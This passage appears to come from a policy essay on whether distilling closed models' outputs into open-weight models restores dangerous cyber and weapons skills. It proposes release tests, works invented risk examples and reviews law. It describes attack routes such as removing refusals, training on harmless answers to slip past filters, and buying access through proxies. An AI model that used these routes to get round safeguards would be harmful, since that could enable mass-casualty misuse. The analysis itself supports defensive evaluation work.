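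Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for evaluation, then broadened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot compared versions of K3.1 Pro trained with and without cyber-related data. This comparison measured the effect of removing the data, but not whether a teacher model could restore the cyber skills.

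### Official guidance

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing an open-weight model's worst case requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, and that researchers don't yet know how to estimate that harm rigorously.

The framework by Tse and colleagues explicitly includes distillation among the modifications that a worst-case analysis must cover, but it does so in a passage on whether a model's safeguards survive tampering. A developer could follow that advice by checking whether distillation removes refusals, without testing whether distilling from a stronger teacher model adds capability.

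Tse and colleagues also summarise the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They write that providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. A company that modifies such a model enough to change its capabilities significantly becomes a provider itself, a rule that could cover METR's example of the biology start-up. Tse and colleagues mention no specific duty to test distillation.

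The Frontier Model Forum classes assessments like METR's as "methodology reviews", according to METR. Reviewers can check whether a test is sound, but somebody still has to decide what it should include. Tse and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment. These challenges are a good reason for developers to test open models thoroughly before release, when they can still withhold them.

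### Designing a test that includes a teacher

Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers test for uplift before release while allowing for improvements in closed models. They don't specify a procedure, but their chemistry experiments and later research suggest at least four training conditions, all starting from a copy of the model without refusals:

| Training | What the score estimates |
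|---|---|
| None | The capability the model already has |
| The model's own answers | The effect of further training without a stronger teacher |
| Harmless answers from a closed model with its safeguards on | What an outsider could add if the safeguards worked perfectly |
| Harmful and harmless answers from a helpful-only model | A rough upper limit with current teachers |

The third condition should use a teacher that outsiders can access, with its provider's filters and hidden reasoning in place. Otherwise the test could attribute to the open model a risk that the provider's safeguards prevent. A helpful-only teacher is less realistic, but it covers future jailbreaks and leaks that the developer can't foresee. If the student stays well below the danger level even with this teacher, the developer can be fairly confident that current teachers wouldn't raise it to that level either.

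That upper limit is approximate, because the strongest model is not always the best teacher, as the mathematics experiments showed. A careful test would therefore use two or three teachers from different model families.

The training data matters as much as the teacher model. Training only on harmless answers shows what happens when the closed model's safeguards block every dangerous request, but the open model's developer doesn't control those safeguards and can't assume they will always work. The chemistry student model gained more from harmful answers than from harmless ones, so a test limited to harmless data could miss a substantial part of the risk. For cyber, the data should include agent trajectories as well as finished answers.

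Testers could also underestimate a model's risk if they use harmless questions from the wrong field, as the chemistry results for neighbouring fields suggest. They should therefore search for the most useful harmless material, as an attacker would, and keep the details private.

The test budget has to limit both computing power and the number of teacher answers. The limit on answers should reflect how many an attacker could collect before the provider noticed, but providers haven't published that figure. Training student models on different numbers of answers, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000, would at least show whether the result depends heavily on the limit.

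A lack of computing power is less likely to stop an attacker. Casper and colleagues note that some tampering attacks may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though testing every possible attack would be far too expensive. They say it is unclear whether obtaining training data is a serious obstacle. Distillation could remove much of that obstacle because the teacher model generates the data.

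A badly trained student can also make a dangerous model look safe, as in the reasoning experiments where undertrained students left most of their answers unfinished. Testers should tune the training until further changes no longer improve the student, and add reinforcement learning for tasks where a computer can check the results.

Finally, the developer needs to compare the student with the best open models already available, after giving those models the same training. This shows how much the new release would add for attackers. But if this comparison alone decides the release, risk can build up in small steps. Suppose the danger level is 60, the best open model scores 50, and each new release may score up to 3 points more than the last. The fourth release could then score 62, even though no release added more than 3 points. Setting a fixed maximum score before the test prevents this.

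### When the teacher improves after release

The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025, but an attacker can now train it on the outputs of models much stronger than o3. In chemistry, training the same student on newer teachers improved it considerably. Because the weights stay public indefinitely, a distillation test done before release is out of date as soon as a better teacher appears.

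One response is to set a safety margin, so that the developer withholds the weights unless the student stays well below the danger level. Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A margin is simple to apply, but its size is a guess without evidence about future teachers. The developer may set it too small and be falsely reassured, or set it too large and withhold useful models unnecessarily.

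To set the margin, the developer can train the same student on the outputs of successive closed models and measure how much its score rises with each. This works only if the older models are still available or somebody has saved their outputs. Three or four teachers give a rough trend at best. The student may stop improving because it is too small or lacks the knowledge to learn more, or it may improve suddenly if a new teacher makes an unusually large jump, as two closed models did in cyber in April 2026.

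The forecast may only need to cover a year or two, because an attacker has little reason to use an old open model once a better one that runs on the same hardware is available. But this reasoning is risky if every developer assumes that somebody else will soon release something more dangerous.

Retesting a model after release lets evaluators measure what they previously had to forecast. AISI already tests open models after release. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests when a developer makes a material change to a model's data, training or tools. A model should also be retested when a much better teacher model becomes available, even though the open model hasn't changed.

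If retesting after release gives a bad result, the developer can warn defenders and use the result to inform its next release, and closed providers can restrict their models' outputs in the relevant field. But no one can remove the copies people have already downloaded, so retesting, though useful for checking a forecast, is a poor substitute for allowing a safety margin in the original release decision.

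Staged release is a limited exception, because a developer that first offers the model through its own service can test distillation from new teacher models while it still controls the weights. Thinking Machines describes hosted fine-tuning as a useful intermediate stage, in which customers train the model on their own data but the provider can monitor them and revoke access.

### A release decision with invented scores

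Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold of 60 on a test of hazardous skill and wants the model to stay below it for at least a year. It uses this rule:

Publish only if: score today + (yearly gain from better teachers × years) + measurement error < threshold

The developer trains the student on harmless answers from three closed models released six months apart, and the student scores 45, 48 and 51. Better teachers therefore add about 6 points a year. The measurement error is 3 points. For simplicity, the developer assumes the same yearly gain for every condition with a teacher.

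| Condition | Score today | Upper estimate after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed, no further training | 41 | – |
| Trained on its own answers | 43 | – |
| Trained on the newest closed model's harmless answers | 51 | 60 |
| Trained on a helpful-only model's answers | 56 | 65 |
| Best existing open model, trained on the same harmless answers | 54 | 63 |

Without a stronger teacher, the model looks safe by a wide margin. With one, it stays below 60 today, but the estimate of 60 after a year fails the rule. The helpful-only estimate of 65 fails it clearly. Under this rule, the developer should not publish the weights.

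But the existing open model is already more dangerous after the same harmless training, scoring 54 against the new model's 51. An attacker would probably choose the existing model, so withholding the new one would prevent little harm in the short run. A developer concerned only with added risk would release it. The fixed threshold is still useful, because it would never prevent a release if every developer made an exception whenever a rival had released a more dangerous model.

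The developer could retrain the model without hazardous text and repeat the test, or keep offering it through a monitored service. Delaying release wouldn't lower the student's score, since the teachers would keep improving, but it could give defences time to improve. Tse and colleagues argue that how much capability is safe to release depends partly on how well society can withstand misuse.

The outcome also depends on assumptions that a developer might be tempted to adjust. If the period is six months instead of a year, the harmless-answer estimate is 51 + 3 + 3, or 57, and the model passes that condition. The developer should therefore publish the threshold, the period and the choice of teacher before it sees any scores.

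### Objections to testing with a teacher

Testers can give existing open models the same training as the new one and compare the results. This addresses the objection that a dangerous result may reflect the teacher's knowledge rather than the student's. A strong enough teacher might make almost any open model dangerous, which would count against every release equally. If an older model reaches the same score as the new one, the new one has added little. But the older model may score lower, because students can perform very differently after training on the same material, as two Qwen models did in the LIMO experiments. A new model that makes a teacher's answers much more useful to an attacker contributes to the risk, even if all the new knowledge comes from the teacher.

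Small developers may not have a helpful-only teacher or millions of dollars for computing. They can instead use a strong open-weight model with its refusals removed, which will be far enough ahead of many smaller students to teach them something. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides free software for measuring dangerous capability after a model's safeguards are removed. This covers the first step of the test but not distillation from a teacher. A government institute could run the more expensive test conditions.

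Not every release needs the full test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators should prefer a less burdensome evaluation when it is equally effective, and that researchers should document both burden and effectiveness so that regulators can compare evaluations. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier. A developer could start with a less burdensome test on harmless answers and stop there if the student model remained far below both the threshold and existing open models.

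A closed provider's terms of service may forbid using its outputs to train another model, even for a safety test. CTF-Dojo avoided closed teachers for this reason. Providers could make a narrow exception for registered tests, with a limit on the number of answers and a requirement to delete the student model afterwards. They would learn how useful their outputs are to attackers. But they also compete with open-weight developers and might benefit if a test delayed a rival's release, so an independent institute would be a better judge than either company. Until providers allow such tests, developers can legally use an open teacher, though the test will be weaker.

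The hardest objection to answer is that testers must create the dangerous model whose risks they want to measure. If the developer then decides against release, the trained copy may be more dangerous than any model attackers could otherwise get, and someone could steal it. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned weights and published only a general account of the method. Testers should also restrict access to the training answers, because anyone who obtained them could use them to train another model.

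Testers can reduce this risk by starting with harmless answers and collecting harmful ones only if the first result is too close to the threshold to decide. They can also use harmless tasks that require similar skills, as OpenAI did in most of its biology tests, though these give less direct evidence about weapons. A developer that can't protect the trained copy should leave the most dangerous test condition to an institute that can.

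## Whether the risk belongs to the open release or to the closed model's provider

When an attacker trains an open model on a closed model's answers, the harm depends on both models. It can happen even if both companies tested their models carefully, the open model was too weak to be dangerous at release, and the closed model never gave a dangerous answer. People disagree about who should test, monitor or withhold what.

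### Dividing the risk between two models

Suppose a malicious group's chance of success depends on which models it can use. These figures are invented:

| Models available to the group | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Open model only | 20% |
| Closed model only, with its safeguards on | 25% |
| Both | 60% |

The two models together add 50 percentage points, but how much each one adds depends on whether the other is already there. The open release adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10 to 20) and 35 if it comes second (from 25 to 60). The closed model adds 15 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such joint results in 1953, which is to average what each contributor adds over every possible order:

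Open model's share = (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 points

Closed model's share = (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5 points

The shares add up to 50, so the method counts all of the risk exactly once. Separate assessments can miss some of the risk or count it twice. If each company ignores the other's model, they report 10 and 15 points and leave out the other 25. If each assumes that the other's model is available, they report 35 and 40, which counts those 25 points twice.

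The double counting doesn't matter when a company is deciding whether to release a model. If the closed model is already on sale, publishing the open one raises the group's chance by 35 percentage points, so the open model's developer should use that figure. The averages are for dividing a total, such as the cost of compensating victims.

These results don't settle who is to blame, partly because giving both orders of release equal weight is only a convention. In the chemistry study, Llama was already public when Anthropic released a better teacher model. Using the actual order would assign the larger addition to Anthropic, even if Meta could have foreseen better teachers.

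The shares also change with the number of companies. Suppose another provider sells an equally good closed model. The group needs only one closed model, so its chances stay the same. But the open model now comes first in a third of the possible orders, where it adds 10 points. In the other two-thirds it comes after at least one closed model and adds 35. Its share rises to 26.7 points, although its developer has done nothing different. The original provider's share falls to 11.7, and the new provider has the same share.

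Blame usually depends on other things, such as what each company knew, what precautions it took and how much good its product does. The calculation also leaves out the attacker, who is more to blame than either company. Nobody has real figures for the table, because no published experiment measures the success of real attacks.

### The case for holding the open developer responsible

The strongest reason to hold the open developer responsible is that nobody can recall published weights, whereas a closed model's provider can change its filters the day after it learns of a new kind of misuse.

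The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House's committee on competition with China, compares Chinese open models to the Huawei equipment that American phone carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees expect models to be harder to remove because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They also estimate that stripping a leading open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

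Their main example is Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.AI. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's own developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. Whether or not distillation contributed, Zhipu's release had largely undone the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

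An open developer could reply that it has no control over the teachers that other companies release later. If it had to answer for everything a future teacher might add, it could hardly publish any capable model. Losing those models would be more than an inconvenience. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, announcing plans to publish the weights of Meta's most advanced model, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. His argument doesn't answer the concern about misuse, but it is a good reason not to make open developers liable for every conceivable combination of model and teacher.

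The reply is also weaker than it was in 2024, because developers now know that better teacher models will arrive and can account for them before releasing an open model.

### The case for holding the provider responsible

The provider's model supplies the missing ability, and the provider earns money from each answer. It also keeps the logs and can still refuse, slow down or ban a customer after the open model can no longer be recalled. When a new closed model makes an old open one more dangerous, as happened in the chemistry study, the new launch causes the increase in risk. It seems odd to hold only the open model's developer responsible for that increase when it took no new action.

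In June 2026, the US government treated weak safeguards on closed models as the provider's problem, whoever might exploit them, although it was concerned with direct misuse rather than distillation. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. This was the first time the US had applied export controls directly to a model's weights.

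Assigning the risk to the closed model's provider is harder to defend when the attacker collects only harmless answers, because the provider has then supplied only the service it sells to thousands of honest customers.

Blaming the provider also doesn't account for most of the gains in hacking skill described earlier, which came from open teacher models with no provider involved. Holding providers responsible for everything their customers' models learn also gives them a respectable excuse to forbid all distillation, which would protect their business from competitors as well as the public from harm.

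### Duties for whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, regardless of who contributed most to causing it. In the invented example, suppose the provider could spend $6 million on identity checks that would lower the group's chance from 60 to 48 percent, while the open developer could spend $15 million removing hazardous text from its training data, which would lower it from 60 to 45 percent.

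Provider's cost per point = $6 million / 12 = $0.5 million

Open developer's cost per point = $15 million / 15 = $1 million

The provider should introduce identity checks first, even though the open developer would achieve more by filtering the data. Filtering might still be worthwhile afterwards, if enough of its effect remained. The harms of each measure have to include what honest users lose, such as when a drug researcher can't get an answer. These losses are the hardest part to estimate because they don't show up as a bill.

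In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman recommend that providers improve detection, sue the proxy services that resell access, and check the identity of customers, especially those who buy in large volumes. They leave sanctions to the government, because a proxy service replaces its banned accounts and no single company can put it out of business. They are mainly concerned with Chinese competitors, but the same measures would hinder a malicious group that bought access through a proxy. They recommend no duties for open developers, which is a serious gap if the concern is misuse.

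The open developer can most easily reduce the risk before release. After that, the provider is better placed to do so. It would therefore be sensible for the open developer to run the worst-case tests, and for the provider to monitor how people use its outputs and check whether each new model is a much better teacher for distillation than earlier ones.

This approach creates one bad incentive. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the power to act later, and could then claim that any further duty belongs to somebody else. The law can avoid rewarding this by treating the decision to publish as a chance to prevent the harm, and often the cheapest one. With that correction, assigning duties by cost is the most useful of the three positions, because it gives both companies something specific to do and doesn't require agreement about blame first.

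### Marginal risk and its baseline

Defenders of open models often argue that regulators should consider only the risk a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They compare an open model with what people could already do using closed models or older tools such as search engines, and ask how well existing defences would cope. Most of the earlier misuse studies they reviewed had not made this comparison properly.

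The argument is sound but incomplete. If a model only repeats what anyone can find in a library, withholding it prevents almost no harm and deprives people of its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues treat a closed model mainly as a substitute for the open one, so the open one adds less if an attacker can already get help from the closed model. But an attacker who distills uses the closed model to improve the open one, so the closed model's availability makes the open one add more. In the invented example, the open release adds 10 points when there is no closed model and 35 when there is one. A developer that leaves the closed model out of the baseline would miss most of the marginal risk of its release.

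Marginal risk is also misleading when there are many similar models. Suppose five equally good open models are public. Withdrawing one wouldn't lower the group's chance, because the group would use another. Every developer can therefore correctly report a marginal risk of zero. Yet if all five had stayed private, the group's chance would be 25 percent instead of 60. Small increases in risk over time cause the same problem when each developer compares its model only with the latest rival.

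According to Wildeford and Bearman, if Chinese companies publish distilled models with weak safeguards, American companies that judge themselves by marginal risk can justify riskier releases of their own. A closed provider could even justify relaxing its safeguards by citing a rival model that was trained on the provider's outputs.

Reporting total risk alongside marginal risk would make this drift visible. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company has committed to publishing every three to six months, assess both. Anthropic can therefore warn that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous even when its own latest model adds little risk, though the reports don't oblige anyone to act on the warning.

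### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

The large developers publish frameworks describing which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. Under these frameworks, they mostly assess one model at a time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, because the total risk depends on many developers. Anthropic warns that if careful companies pause alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". For chemical and biological weapons, the company recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

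Distillation could fall under the first half of that phrase, because an attacker who collects answers is using the product. But the measures Anthropic lists alongside the phrase are restricting the model's behaviour, detecting policy violations, resisting jailbreaks and protecting the weights. Most of these would do little to stop someone who asks only harmless questions.

Meta publishes open weights, so its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has to address the risk from open releases. Under the framework, whether a model reaches a risk threshold depends on how much it would contribute to a specific threat, and Meta compares each model with a reference class of similar ones. Meta also promises to update its published risk assessment when a closed model becomes open.

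Meta says it tries to capture the upper bound of risk by testing a model with the "scaffolding and tooling available for the proposed deployment scenario". Scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent. Someone who downloads the weights can also distill another company's model into them by training on its outputs, which is neither scaffolding nor a tool in the usual sense. A model that depends on another model for this training can still contribute substantially to a threat, so Meta could include distillation in its tests without rewriting its thresholds.

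The marginal risk clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the other developer. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind likewise accepts that some protections benefit society only if other companies adopt them too. None of that framework's danger levels depends on what another company's model could learn from Google's outputs.

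When these companies discuss other developers, they mostly discuss how a rival's behaviour should affect their own safeguards, and say much less about how their own models might make a rival's models more dangerous. A provider could address this by repeating the chemistry experiment with each new model it releases as the teacher and publishing the result.

### Copying and misuse in the law

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy group, distinguishes three concerns about unauthorised distillation: foreign competitors benefit from American research without paying for it, their governments may put the results to military use, and the student models may lack the teacher's safeguards. Only the third involves misuse by anyone who downloads the model, and most of the legal measures address the other two.

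| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' terms of service | In use | Commercial copying |
| EU rules on modified models | In force | Misuse and other large-scale risks |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Policy, with no penalties of its own | Commercial and strategic copying |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Not passed | Commercial and strategic copying |
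| Bill for federal guidance on distillation | Proposed in October | Foreign copying |
| Export licences for Mythos and Fable | Imposed in June | Misuse |
| House bill on lawsuits against developers | Draft | Harm from AI in general |

#### Contracts and European rules

Providers commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing one, but a malicious group that keeps its student model private isn't competing with anyone. Usage rules also forbid weapons work, but when someone asks only harmless questions, only their purpose breaks the rules, and the provider can't see it. The usual remedies, closing the account or suing for damages, would do little to deter a malicious group anyway.

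Contracts restrict the open model even less. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify software and use it for any purpose.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing misuse, because its duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks can also apply to a company that modifies another company's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

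Harmful distillation can fall far below that line. An attacker who trains Llama 3.3 70B with three passes over 5,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each uses 15 million tokens, whereas Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computing, so the attacker uses about a millionth of the original total. The rule would miss the low-compute changes that worked in the chemistry study. A malicious group would ignore the rule anyway, so its practical value lies in what it requires of the companies whose models the group uses.

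#### The White House memorandum and the Entity List

In April 2026, the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation by foreign companies. It commits the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, developing good defensive practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the memorandum's warning that distillation lets those actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". Misuse is therefore one of the stated reasons for the memorandum, but it addresses "industrial-scale" campaigns, which a group that needs only a few thousand answers doesn't run.

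The main threat against the companies is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans can't export certain goods without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

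Listing can make chips and American business partners harder to get, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing weights. Zhipu was already on the list when it released the model that worried the House committees.

#### Bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The version that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting round access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. The definition applies whether or not the copied capabilities are dangerous.

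The government would have 180 days to identify the foreign attackers and the services that sell them accounts. According to Just Security, officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property but wouldn't have to. Just Security considers this discretion a strength because the US could hold back sanctions in exchange for better behaviour. That makes sense for a company with customers and investors, but a secret group has much less to bargain with.

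Three features of the bill limit its usefulness against misuse. It covers only foreign attackers, so it would not apply to an American group. It lets officials infer an attacker's purpose from signs such as the volume of requests, coordination between accounts and timing that matches another model's development. A small collection of outputs would show few of these signs. The bill also exempts training that the provider has authorised, even if the resulting model is dangerous.

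Critics want a narrower definition. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports the objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary and often change. The suggested definition would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This would be fairer to researchers and ordinary developers, but it would also exclude an attacker who used a genuine account, making the bill even less useful against misuse.

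The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) called for its passage. A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST write guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson's *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). That guidance could also help with misuse if it covers small collections as well as large campaigns.

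Allowing providers to share more information would help against both problems. Just Security proposes that the competition authorities first confirm that companies may exchange narrow technical warnings about distillation. Congress would then write this protection into law, as it did in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. A provider that had banned someone for suspicious questions about virology could then warn its competitors more confidently.

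Other proposals would hold developers directly responsible for harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. If an attack had involved two models, a court would have to decide, as in the invented example, whether each company had contributed enough to be liable.

The House committees recommend punishing illicit extraction and building an American alternative to Chinese open models. The alternative would reduce the country's dependence on Chinese developers. But anyone could also download the American model and train it on a closed model's answers, so its developer would need to test for distillation as carefully as Chinese developers need to.
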